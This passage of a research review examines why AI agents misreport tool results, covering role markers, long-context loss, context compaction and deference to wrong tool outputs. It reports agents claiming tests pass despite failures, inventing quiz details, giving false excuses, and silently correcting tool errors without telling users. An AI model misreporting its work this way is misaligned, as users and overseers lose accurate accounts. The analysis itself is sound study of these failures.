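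The tool marker had a less consistent effect than the others. When Chen and colleagues asked models to check their work, moving the error from the model's reasoning to a tool result significantly increased explicit rejections in six of twelve combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.3 on arithmetic, the tool marker added only 3 percentage points, whereas the memory block added 87. An instruction to treat the memory as true, without checking it, also raised Qwen's adoption of wrong values from 3.3% to 70%.

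These results suggest another way for a guess to end up in a report. A model examines its own reasoning less critically than it examines outside claims, so it might rely on a guess and produce the same false balance even when it correctly keeps track of the guess as its own.

In other experiments, models ignored the markers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained small models to treat the operator's text as instructions and the user's text as material to work on. They then swapped the two texts but left the markers in place. A model that followed the markers should have produced different answers, but the answers hardly changed. The models had learned which kinds of task usually came from the operator. Training on swapped examples reduced this problem but showed that the models also treated whatever came first as the operator's instructions. In one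 test, adding a few harmless sentences before the main instruction cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%.

The wording of a text can also matter more than the marker that labels it as tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that when text in a tool result sounds like a user wrote it, models' internal states represent it mostly as user text.

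Models can also sometimes recognise their own writing by its wording. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' own turns and asked the models whether they had written it. The marker labelled all of this text as the model's, so it couldn't help them tell. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of insertions that went against its usual preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own. More explicit prompting raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%.

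Style was an important clue. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it, and detection fell when the insertion imitated the model's own answers. Success could also mislead models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded, much as people use expectations to guess where a memory came from. Models asked only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that one of their turns had been replaced. An agent may therefore use text from a false source without comment, even if it could identify the source as false when asked.

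Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a less explicit kind of recognition. They measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads probability across many possible next tokens and low when it puts most of the probability on one. Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Authorship and the assistant marker had separate effects. Entropy was lower for the model's own text even under a user marker or with no markers, and it was lowest when that text appeared under the assistant marker.

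This recognition comes from training after the initial stage of learning to predict text. In OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from several stages of training, the effect first appeared only under the assistant marker, and later training extended it to text with other markers or none. The effect also depends on model size and was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters. Low entropy doesn't show that a model can report who wrote a text, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports relied on a different mechanism. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found no distinct internal representation of a model's own messages in 12 of 25 chat models.

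The findings on markers and wording may be compatible. A short sum has hardly any style, so Chen's models had little except its position to go on. A whole sentence that sounds like a user gives a model a strong clue that can conflict with the marker. Most bank balances are more like the sum. The wording of "$4,182.30" doesn't show whether a tool or a model produced it, so the marker matters more and an invented figure is harder to recognise.

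### How far the human comparison goes

Role markers should give agents an advantage over people, but the word-pair experiment didn't test whether models can use them to tell sources apart. The model always wrote the second word in its own reply, so both copied and invented words appeared under the assistant marker. To answer correctly, it had to find the earlier user message and check for a blank. An agent that compares a guess in its reasoning with a tool result should have an easier task, because the two have different markers.

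Ranjan and colleagues also didn't test any tool results. A single English word in a user's message is very different from a page of database output, so we can't use the poor scores of most of these models to estimate how often an agent would attribute its own guess to a database. The experiment shows that some models can lose track of a source while the evidence is still in the conversation, but not that this is what usually happens when agents misreport.

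Similarity makes people more likely to confuse sources, but it seems to affect models differently. Their copying was slightly more accurate when the words were related. In the first experiment, the odds of a reading hallucination were about 26% lower for a pair that the model rated 50 points more related on a 100-point scale. Relatedness had almost no effect on source judgments.

Ranjan and colleagues suggest that related words are easier to copy because they match what the model already predicts. If so, the more surprising a tool result is, the more likely an agent would be to overwrite it. The effect was small, though, and the word pairs varied little in how related they were.

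Unlike a person's memory, the text in a model's context doesn't fade after a delay. A message from the start of the conversation is as complete as the latest one unless the harness removes it. Even so, Llama 3.3's d′ without feedback fell from 2.01 to 1.62 when the number of pairs doubled. If the earlier messages were still available, the model had trouble finding or using the right one among many similar messages.

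## Long transcripts and the loss of tool results

Agents often make dozens of tool calls before they report anything. Suppose a coding agent runs a suite of 240 tests and three fail. It then edits files, reads documentation, runs other programs, and tells the user that the tests pass. According to the long-transcript explanation, the agent received the test log correctly but lost it before writing the report. If so, misreports should become more common as more text comes between a result and the report.

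The log may be hard to find among the rest of the context. The agent may confuse it with a similar log, such as one from a second run of the same tests. Or the harness may have deleted it to save space, leaving only the agent's description of it. None of this explains the invented bank balance, because the corrupted payload in that case was the latest message in a short exchange.

### Finding one result in a long context

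*Lost in the Middle* (2023) placed a document containing an answer at different points among irrelevant documents. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), models answered best when the document was near the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, but found that models generally did best with the most recent text and often did better with the middle than with the start. An agent with this pattern would be most likely to miss its oldest tool results.

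These tests used documents and lists of values, but in *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) used real tool results from a travel-booking service. They asked seven models questions such as how clean a certain rental car was, and lengthened each result from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens by adding records after the original ones. Accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by about 91% for Mistral Large. But some questions asked for the cheapest car or for every car that met a condition, and a longer list makes those questions harder even for a model that reads it well. In a separate test, longer conversations reduced performance by 13% to 40%, but the models had to write the next tool call correctly rather than report a result.

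*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same problems with different amounts of padding between the facts and the question. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space. In one example, a model had to work out x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, with 25,000 spaces before the final question. It correctly found that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

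An agent that did this with a tool result would be giving a false excuse, so an agent that can find a result may still fail to use it. But the effect varied greatly between models, all now old. GPT-4o and Gemini lost no accuracy on simple sums with the same blank padding.

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) came closer to real agent work by giving agents 15 office tasks in simulated email, calendar, database and other services. The instructions stayed the same while the information in those services grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 runs for each model at each length. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks at the shortest length, 34.0% at 128,000 tokens and 14.7% at the longest. GPT-5.2's completion rate fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

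In many of these task failures, the agent didn't misreport anything. Some agents forgot formatting rules, for instance, or stopped looking too soon. But Zeng and colleagues also describe an agent that correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another agent, running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness, used up much of its context on failed searches and eventually made up details of some quizzes and assignments.

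Other things besides length changed in this experiment. A larger database takes more calls to search and offers more chances to make a mistake. Opus 4.5 can read only 200,000 tokens at once, so the harness also had to cut earlier text from the longest runs.

There is also evidence that a long context does not by itself lead models to invent things. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models on descriptions of a fictional universe, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long. Some questions asked for facts that the text never gave. In 5,760 answers to these questions, no model invented one. (A separate experiment gave models up to 160 instructions at once, but it measured only whether they followed the instructions, so it does not show whether instruction load causes fabrication.)

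Instead, models declined to answer more often as the text got longer. When a question contained a false claim about the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused at 2,000 tokens, but refused 89.6% of the time at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 also failed to recall a third of the facts in the text when Eliav gave it 512,000 tokens of Markdown. In three quarters of those errors, it said it didn't have enough information.

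This makes the absence of fabrication less impressive, because a model that refuses every question also scores perfectly on questions with no answer. The experiment used a single document and no tools, so it can't rule out fabrication by agents in long transcripts. But it suggests that length is more likely to produce false excuses than invented values.

### Confusing one result with another

A coding agent usually runs the same tests several times, and the logs are nearly identical apart from the results. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when older information makes newer information harder to remember.

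Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "tools: plunger" followed later by "tools: hammer". At the end, the model had to give the latest word in each category. As the number of updates per category n rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly according to

accuracy ≈ a − b log n,

where a and b depend on the model. Each doubling of the number of updates therefore cost about the same number of percentage points. People also suffer from interference, but their accuracy levels off after a while.

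At first, the models' wrong answers were mostly words from just before the latest one. With more updates, they gave much older words, and eventually many that had never appeared in that category. An agent with the same problem might first report the result of the previous test run and, after many more runs, a result that no run produced.

More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran another experiment with a fixed input length. Every category received the same number of updates, either 125 or 350, but the number of categories the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick's answers were nearly all correct when it was asked about two categories, but fewer than 5% were correct when it was asked about all 46. Input length can't explain that drop. The number of outdated words per category didn't change either, so the experiment shows that the model was less accurate when it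 had to track more categories at once, but doesn't isolate the effect of the outdated words.

Larger models resisted interference better, but models with longer context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) did not. A model that accepts a million tokens may therefore still mix up two test logs.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared how well 39 models recalled the first and latest values in a series of updates, and found a bias towards the earliest. If agents have the same bias, they should sometimes report failures that they have already fixed. Such reports would help to distinguish interference from the effects of training that rewards welcome answers, because that training should produce false reports of success much more often than false reports of failure.

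Neither study used tool results. A test log has more identifying details than a single word, such as a time, a call identifier and its place after a particular edit, so agents may confuse logs less often than these scores suggest.

### When the harness keeps only a summary

Sometimes the result is no longer in the context at all. When a transcript approaches the model's limit, most harnesses replace it with a summary, a process called *context compaction*. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

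1. The harness tracks how many tokens the transcript uses and starts compaction at a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. It discards the transcript and starts a new context with the system prompt (the operator's instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the most recent messages.
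4. The agent carries on until it reaches the threshold again. The next summary then has to draw on the previous one for everything that happened earlier.

Some harnesses can also delete old tool results without summarising them. The coding harness OpenCode replaces the old output with "[Old tool result content cleared]" but keeps the tool's name and arguments, along with anything the agent wrote about the output.

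The instructions for writing a summary can affect which details it keeps. A prompt reproduced in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) asks for "concrete results (tests passing, bug located, ...)", and these examples suggest good news. Longer transcripts may also lose more detail, because *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length of a summary hardly depends on how much text it replaces.

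Here is an invented example of how the three test failures could disappear:

| Stage | Information about the tests |
|---|---|
| Test log | 240 tests run: 237 passed, 3 failed, with the name and error message of each failure |
| Agent's comment on the log | The tests pass except for three that look unrelated to my change |
| First summary | Tests pass, apart from three unrelated failures |
| Second summary | Tests pass. Next step: write up the change |
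| Final report | The tests pass |

The agent guessed that the failures were unrelated, the first summary stated the guess as fact, and the second omitted it as unimportant. Since 98.75% of the tests did pass, each version differs only slightly from the one before, but the user ends up with the wrong answer. The final report is consistent with everything the agent can still read, but it is a misreport because it contradicts the log the agent received.

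Compaction also removes the markers that distinguish tool results from the model's own words. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that OpenAI's Codex even introduces the summary as the work of another language model. The model's own guess then comes back to it as outside information, with nothing to mark it as a guess. People make externalising errors by misjudging a memory, but here the harness presents the guess to the model as external.

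Small losses add up over repeated summaries. As an illustration, suppose each summary has a 98% chance of preserving a particular detail, and the agent never recovers a detail once it is gone. The chance that the detail survives ten summaries is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If the three failures are separate details with independent chances of surviving each summary, all three survive ten summaries only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). Some runs have more than ten. When Salle and colleagues set the threshold at 160,000 tokens, GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

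Real losses don't happen at such a steady rate. Salle and colleagues checked whether summaries preserved three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If each summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, only about 2% would have survived ten rounds, but about a third did. Rules that survive the first summary seem more likely to survive the next.

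### What summaries get wrong

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 26,881 entries in summaries written for an agent that worked with simulated apps. They used another model to check whether each entry had a source in a tool's output or the previous summary. At most 17.9% had neither. Of the exact identifiers, 3.4% were unsupported, compared with 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of items on the to-do list. This fits the test example, where the judgment that the failures don't matter is a bigger risk than a miscopied "237 passed".

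They also traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of these entries, and three entries contradicted a tool output. Most of the harm came from misstating the user's request. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend only the movie titles the friend had asked for, but the summary described the task as sending "the comma-separated movie list", so the agent sent every title. The three contradictions, which are closer to misreported tool results, account for fewer than one in ten of the failures.

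Summaries can also contradict what an agent has already worked out. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent had established that an extension could intercept another program's copy function. Of 35 summaries of this work, 26 contained a flat claim that this was impossible, and one included a mechanism that did not exist. In the runs with a Qwen model, however, these false claims had no clear connection with the outcome, and several agents corrected them after rereading the code.

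How much compaction matters therefore depends on whether the agent can and does check again. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had completed in three out of three attempts, stopped the agent partway through each, and replaced its transcript with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summary-writing models, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. Compaction may not account for the whole drop, because the agent got no more actions than the original run had left, and an agent that succeeds three times can still fail on the fourth.

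The timing of compaction had opposite effects on web search and coding. In web search, success fell from 52.9% when compaction happened a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it happened three quarters of the way through. In coding, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A coding agent can reread its edits in its files, but search results exist only in the transcript. Some agents repeated lost work until they ran out of actions, and others stopped too early because the summary presented tentative evidence as settled.

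Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long programming and research tasks whether compaction happened often or rarely. Here, too, most of the agent's progress was saved on disk. A coding agent that no longer has its test log can run the tests again, but it has little reason to do so if the summary already contains "tests pass". The test example is a plausible mechanism, but none of these experiments measured how often a final report misstated a result that compaction had removed.

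### Results the model never fully receives

A harness can also lose results when the context is nearly empty. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent that diagnosed faults from records of a computer's activity. Its harness cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters, which damaged 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window. Among the damaged results, one list near the end reached the model in just 4.7% of calls.

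When they reintroduced this fault in a controlled experiment, the agent identified the cause in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the fault. It needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53, because it had to find the same information elsewhere. In a harder case, where the cut removed evidence that the agent had no other good way to find, it succeeded in none of five runs, compared with three of six with complete results. Missing text may therefore lead to wrong answers only when the agent can't find the information another way, and otherwise just add work.

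Other harnesses save a long result to a file and let the agent open it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a chemistry simulator that wrote a full report. Agents could also tell the simulator to save selected values, with more digits, to a second file. Three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and usually relied on the second file. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751, but GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in the second file, cut off the last digits and answered 2.750.

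To check that the difference came from how the result arrived, they stopped GPT-5.2 just after a successful simulation and continued the same run twice, once with the report in the context and once with it in a file. Accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the file. GPT-5.4 also often skipped the report, but its overall accuracy did not fall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in only about one run in ten.

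## When prior knowledge overrides the tool result

Sometimes an agent reports something other than the tool result, even when that result is short, complete and the latest message in the context. In Soni's example of result-ignoring, the tool returns a share price of $247.83, but the model's training data suggests about $180, and the agent answers $180. According to the prior-knowledge explanation, the model's expectation overrode the tool result.

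This explanation works best for facts that the model could have learned in training. For such facts, the model is sometimes right to use its own answer, because tool results can also be wrong. To judge whether models rely too much on prior knowledge, we first need to know when they should use it instead of the tool result.

### When should a model keep its own answer?

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to its answer and splits the rest equally among k alternatives. Suppose also that the tool is right 95% of the time and, when it errs, is equally likely to return any of the wrong answers. If the tool returns a different answer from the model's, the disagreement could have arisen in three ways.

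| What is true | Chance that the tool returns this particular answer |
|---|---|
| The model is right and the tool is wrong | 0.80 × 0.05/k = 0.04/k |
| The tool is right and the model is wrong | (0.20/k) × 0.95 = 0.19/k |
| Both are wrong | (k − 1) × (0.20/k) × (0.05/k) = 0.01(k − 1)/k² |

The chance that the model is right is its row divided by the total:

P(model is right) = 0.04 / [0.04 + 0.19 + 0.01(k − 1)/k]

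An answer that the model was 80% sure of has now only about a 17% chance of being right. The chance is 17.4% with one alternative and falls towards 16.7% as the number of alternatives grows.

To find the break-even point, call the model's confidence p and the tool's reliability t. The model's answer is more likely than the tool's when

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t,

which simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore keep its answer only if it is more confident than the tool is reliable. If it is 99% sure and the tool is 95% reliable, its answer still has about an 83% chance after the disagreement. GPT-4o was right to reject the calculator response that gave 5 × 16 as 96, because a capable model can be almost certain of a sum that simple.

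A model should be more willing to reject a tool result it finds very implausible. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its own answer, there are 100 alternatives, and it gives the one the tool returned only a thousandth of the remaining 20%. The model's own answer then has a 58% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that the tool's errors are spread evenly. If the tool has a known weakness, such as confusing people with similar names, the model should trust it less when a result looks like that kind of error.

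An agent that keeps its own answer should still mention that the tool returned something else. The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is informative, which was not true of most models in the word-pair experiment.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, derive a similar threshold. They use log-odds, a scale on which 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 2.94, and describe a change of mind as

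ρ = η + λ(ν − η).

Here η is the model's initial log-odds for the correct answer, ν is the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and ρ is the model's final log-odds. The weight λ runs from 0, where the model ignores the evidence, to 1, where it adopts it completely. They prove that the best λ is 0 whenever η is at least the average ν across the tool's possible results. For a yes-or-no question and a tool that is right 95% of the time, that average is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65, or about 93% confidence.

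Zhao and colleagues then looked for harm above this threshold in problems that models solved with Python or Wikipedia. When Qwen3-Coder-30B's initial confidence in the correct answer exceeded the estimated support from the tool, 15.2% of its updates turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% of its other updates. A model that starts out confident has more room to get worse, so they also shuffled the updates between questions. The probability of the correct answer fell from above half to below half in 15.3% of the real cases and 6.1% of the shuffled ones.

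This can happen even when the tool is right. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The model initially gave a 99% probability to the correct option, which accepted both 98,770 and an equivalent formula. Python confirmed that the formula equals 98,770, but the model then switched to an option that gave only the number.

### Testing models with surprising results

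Soni's ToolFailBench uses simulated tools whose results contradict what a model plausibly remembers. It has 750 tasks that require a tool, divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model decides whether to call the tool, receives the result if it does, and then must answer without making more calls. A rule-based program and two language models classify the outcome by majority vote.

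The 19 models in the main comparison ignored the tool result in a median of 2.82% of tasks, with rates ranging from 0.67% for two Qwen models to 30.43% for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates count all 750 tasks, including those in which the model never called the tool and so had no result to ignore. To correct for this, the last column of the table divides each rate by the share of tasks in which the model called the tool.

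| Model | Ignored the result, as a share of all tasks | Ignored the result, as a share of tasks with a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.67% | 0.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.74% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.41% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.11% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.48% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.17% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.43% | 38.3% |

Ignoring the tool's result was uncommon except in the two Llama models. But the test made it less likely by instructing models to trust the tool. The finance prompt calls the tool's result the ground truth and includes the rule "Never substitute a remembered value for a tool-returned value". Agents without such instructions might ignore results more often.

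The best evidence for the influence of prior knowledge is the difference between subject areas. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate of ignoring the tool result was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Finance tasks involve share prices, market values and price-to-earnings ratios, which appear often in training data, so Soni suggests that plausible remembered values compete with the tool result.

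This comparison is less reliable than the main results because it uses only the rule-based program, which looks for the expected value in the answer and can miss a faithful paraphrase. Across the benchmark, the two language models together overruled the program in 8.4% of judgments. The three raters also agreed least about finance. Soni treats the difference as descriptive and doesn't conclude that finance is inherently harder.

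The benchmark also has no matching tasks in which the tool returns what the model expects. If a model ignored a surprising share price in 5% of tasks and an unsurprising one in 4%, prior knowledge would explain very little. Soni stores the value that a model is likely to remember for each task, but the published rates don't show how often the wrong answers matched it.

### Giving up correct answers

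Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, measured what each model would have answered without a tool instead of assuming it. They used 542 factual questions with short answers, mostly about people and dates. The procedure has two stages:

1. The model answers the question from memory. It has to give its best guess and may not refuse.
2. In a new prompt, the model reads that it has called a tool, sees the tool's output and answers the same question again. The output may contain the right answer, a wrong answer or an error message. In a fourth condition there is no output.

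With three wordings of the instructions, this gives 542 × 4 × 3 = 6,504 test cases for each model. The wrong answers are meant to be believable, so for many questions about people, the substitute has the same occupation as the right person and was born within 45 years of them.

One question is which actor played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series M\*A\*S\*H. The model correctly answers Harry Morgan from memory, but when the tool returns McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, the model answers McLean Stevenson.

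This was typical. The table shows the results for four instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions) with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer is right | No conflict | Kept its own answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| The model's own answer is wrong | Followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases |

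Signal detection theory helps to show how indiscriminate this was. Count following the tool as a hit when only the tool is right, and as a false alarm when only the model is right. Llama-3.1-8B had a hit rate of 93.1%. It kept its own correct answer in 17.1% of cases, and if it followed the tool in all the others, its false-alarm rate was 82.9%. This gives

d′ = 1.48 − 0.95 = 0.53

c = −½ (1.48 + 0.95) = −1.22.

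The model could barely tell when to follow the tool, and was heavily biased towards following it.

But giving up a correct answer isn't always a mistake, because the answer may have been a lucky guess. The models had to answer every question, even if only by guessing, and their answers from memory were right for only 67 to 162 of the 542 questions. When Varlamov and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B answer "UNKNOWN" in a pilot, it did so for 104 of 107 questions. By the break-even rule, a model with so little confidence should follow any reasonably reliable tool. In this test the tool was wrong as often as it was right, but the prompt didn't include that information.

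Varlamov and colleagues also tried wrong answers that were much less plausible, such as a person from a different country or born at least 150 years earlier or later. A sensible model should reject these more readily, but none of the four kept its correct answer significantly more often. Ranjan and colleagues suggested that models might overwrite surprising information more often than expected information. If so, the models should have readily overwritten these implausible values, but they still copied most of them.

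Probes of Llama and Gemma found that the right answer still ranked near the top internally, so the models had not simply lost it. Prompts and extra training made models keep more of their correct answers, but often made them worse at using tools in other ways.

### Do larger and newer models defer less?

Varlamov and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, which kept 21% of its correct answers, more than the smaller models did. The result depends on how the test is built. The same model had kept 83.7% in an earlier version of the benchmark, which used different questions and less carefully chosen wrong answers.

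Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that deference to the tool grew with model size, at least among small models. Their agent assigned research papers to one of 40 subjects. Its tool was a graph neural network, a program that classified each paper using citations. The agent's answer matched the tool's about 60% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and at least 97.6% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one.

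Deferring was usually the better choice there. Without the tool, the larger agent classified 16% to 42% of the papers correctly, depending on how similar the linked papers were, while the tool classified 30% to 71% correctly. The agent could also request a score that flagged likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made only one call and never requested the score. On papers whose linked papers mostly shared their subject, the tool was right 71% of the time, but choosing the best available answer for each paper would have raised accuracy to 93%.

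Recent models are more resistant to wrong tool results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 90 questions with stored search results to Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered correctly without the search and then saw a result containing a particular wrong answer, it switched to that answer in 33% to 40% of cases. The small models in MemToC gave up their own answers in at least 83% of cases. The 2026 sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, but even the top of that range is far below 83%.

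Models may also be less likely to repeat a wrong answer from search results than one a tool gives directly. Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong answers as snippets from a document search. When neither source was right, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 35 percentage points less often, and Llama-3.1-8B 11 points less often. The other models showed no clear change.

Zhao and colleagues also found that how a prompt framed a misleading clue affected how often models changed their answers. They took clues that had caused models to abandon confident, correct answers and inserted them into different prompts. On average, models changed their answers in 49.8% of cases when the prompt presented the clue as coming from a tool, and in 44.1% when it presented the clue as context. The rate was 69.2% when the prompt encouraged the model to reflect, and 19.1% when it limited how much the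 model should trust the tool. These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers selected cases in which the clues had already misled models.

### Disagreements the user never hears about

An agent that changes its answer could at least tell the user that the tool result contradicted its prior knowledge. Two annotators checked for this in 120 answers in which a MemToC model had received a wrong tool result, and found no mention of the disagreement. With a sample of this size, the true rate of such mentions could still be as high as 3%.

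The annotators counted only answers that referred to the model's own knowledge, so a complaint that the tool's output looked irrelevant didn't count. In the earlier version of the benchmark, 11 of 118 answers mentioned a conflict, but the questions and the counting rule have changed since. Most of the models were small, and the standard prompt didn't ask them to mention disagreements.

Models can also correct a wrong result without mentioning it. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, researchers started from successful runs in which agents used tools to answer questions that required several pieces of information. They made one important tool output wrong, missing or irrelevant, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, but in nearly two thirds of those (54.8% of all judged runs), it never acknowledged that the earlier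 evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually didn't notice fluent but wrong evidence.

The right answer could have come from prior knowledge overriding the tool result or from later tool calls, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Accurate tool results probably helped, because *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that when misleading results keep coming, agents can do worse than with no tool feedback at all.

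When an agent silently corrects a tool's error, the user gets the right answer, but the problem with the tool stays hidden. If a bank's agent corrected a faulty exchange rate without reporting it, for example, nobody would know to repair the tool, and another agent might trust it next time.

### Why Llama looks stubborn in one test and deferential in another

Llama-3.1-8B ignored 38% of the results it received in ToolFailBench, but followed 93.1% of the correct results that contradicted it in MemToC. Qwen2.5-7B was consistent, ignoring about 7% of results in ToolFailBench and failing to follow about 8% of the correct ones in MemToC. The difference between the benchmarks therefore doesn't hold for models in general, and something specific to Llama needs explaining.

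The benchmarks differ in several ways.

| | ToolFailBench | MemToC |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the tool call | The model | The experimenters, before the model answers |
| Instructions about the result | Report it as the truth (finance prompt) | Use it together with your own judgment |
| Whether the result is right | The scoring always treats it as right | Right and wrong equally often |
| The model's prior answer | A value the model is likely to remember | The answer the model gave without a tool |
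| What counts as ignoring the result | Any answer that does not reflect it, including an empty or generic one | Keeping the earlier answer; refusals and other answers have separate categories |

The last row may matter most. Suppose the tool returns a share price of $247.83 and the model replies, "I have looked up the current share price for you." ToolFailBench's scoring instructions classify this as result-ignoring, even though the model didn't use a remembered price. MemToC would not count it as keeping the model's own answer. A weak model that often fails to finish its answer would therefore appear to override tool results with its own knowledge in ToolFailBench, but not in MemToC.

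At least some of Llama-3.1-8B's failures to use a tool result seem to have nothing to do with trusting its memory. MemToC's standard prompt includes a sentence telling the model that it can't call the tool again and must answer now. When Varlamov and colleagues removed that sentence, Llama followed correct results 9.3 percentage points less often, but it was no more likely to keep its own correct answer when the tool was wrong.

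Llama also often fails to make valid tool calls. In another experiment, Varlamov and colleagues had models call the tools themselves on questions they could already answer. When the server forced Llama-3.1-8B to write its call in the correct format, its answer matched the tool's in 99.2% of cases. When the model could choose freely, as in ToolFailBench, the match rate fell to 32.8%. The model often wrote arguments of the wrong type, such as the text "true" instead of a true-or-false value, so the server rejected the call.

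This shows how a formatting problem can make a model look as if it disregards its tools. It doesn't directly explain the 38%, though, because ToolFailBench should count a rejected call as a skipped tool rather than an ignored result.

Llama's behaviour on other ToolFailBench tasks also makes over-reliance on memory an unlikely explanation. The benchmark includes 250 questions that need no tool, and Llama-3.1-8B called one for 98.39% of them. I would expect a model that relied too heavily on memory to answer at least some of these directly. Confirming my reading would require checking each case where Llama ignored a tool result, to count how many answers contain a remembered value and how many contain no value.

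### How often does prior knowledge win?

The highest estimate comes from Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*. They prompted seven models to answer exam and mathematics questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. The answers differed for 14.1% of questions with GPT-4o and 83.2% with a small model based on Llama 3. (The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its table average about 40%.)

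They then gave each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o got the question wrong 41.9% of the time when only the tool-based answer was right, an error they call memory bias, and 41.7% of the time when only the answer from memory was right. It therefore chose correctly only slightly more often than chance and showed no overall preference for memory or tools.

The model had to choose between two finished answers that it had written itself, which differs from the situation of an agent that has just received a tool result. On a mathematics problem, the tool-based answer may also depend on code that the model wrote badly. Tools were also not always the better source. For the reasoning model QwQ, the answer from memory was right and the tool-based answer wrong on 33.4% of all questions, while the reverse was true on only 5.6%.

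The other experiments suggest that prior knowledge rarely overrides a correct tool result. MemToC's four small models failed to follow a correct result that contradicted them in 6.9% to 14.0% of cases. For 17 of Soni's 19 models, the equivalent figure was at most about 7% of the tasks in which they called a tool. Both are upper limits on the effect of prior knowledge, because they include refusals, incomplete answers and values that did not come from the model's memory. The rate could be higher for current models without instructions to trust the tool, because they seem more willing to reject wrong results.

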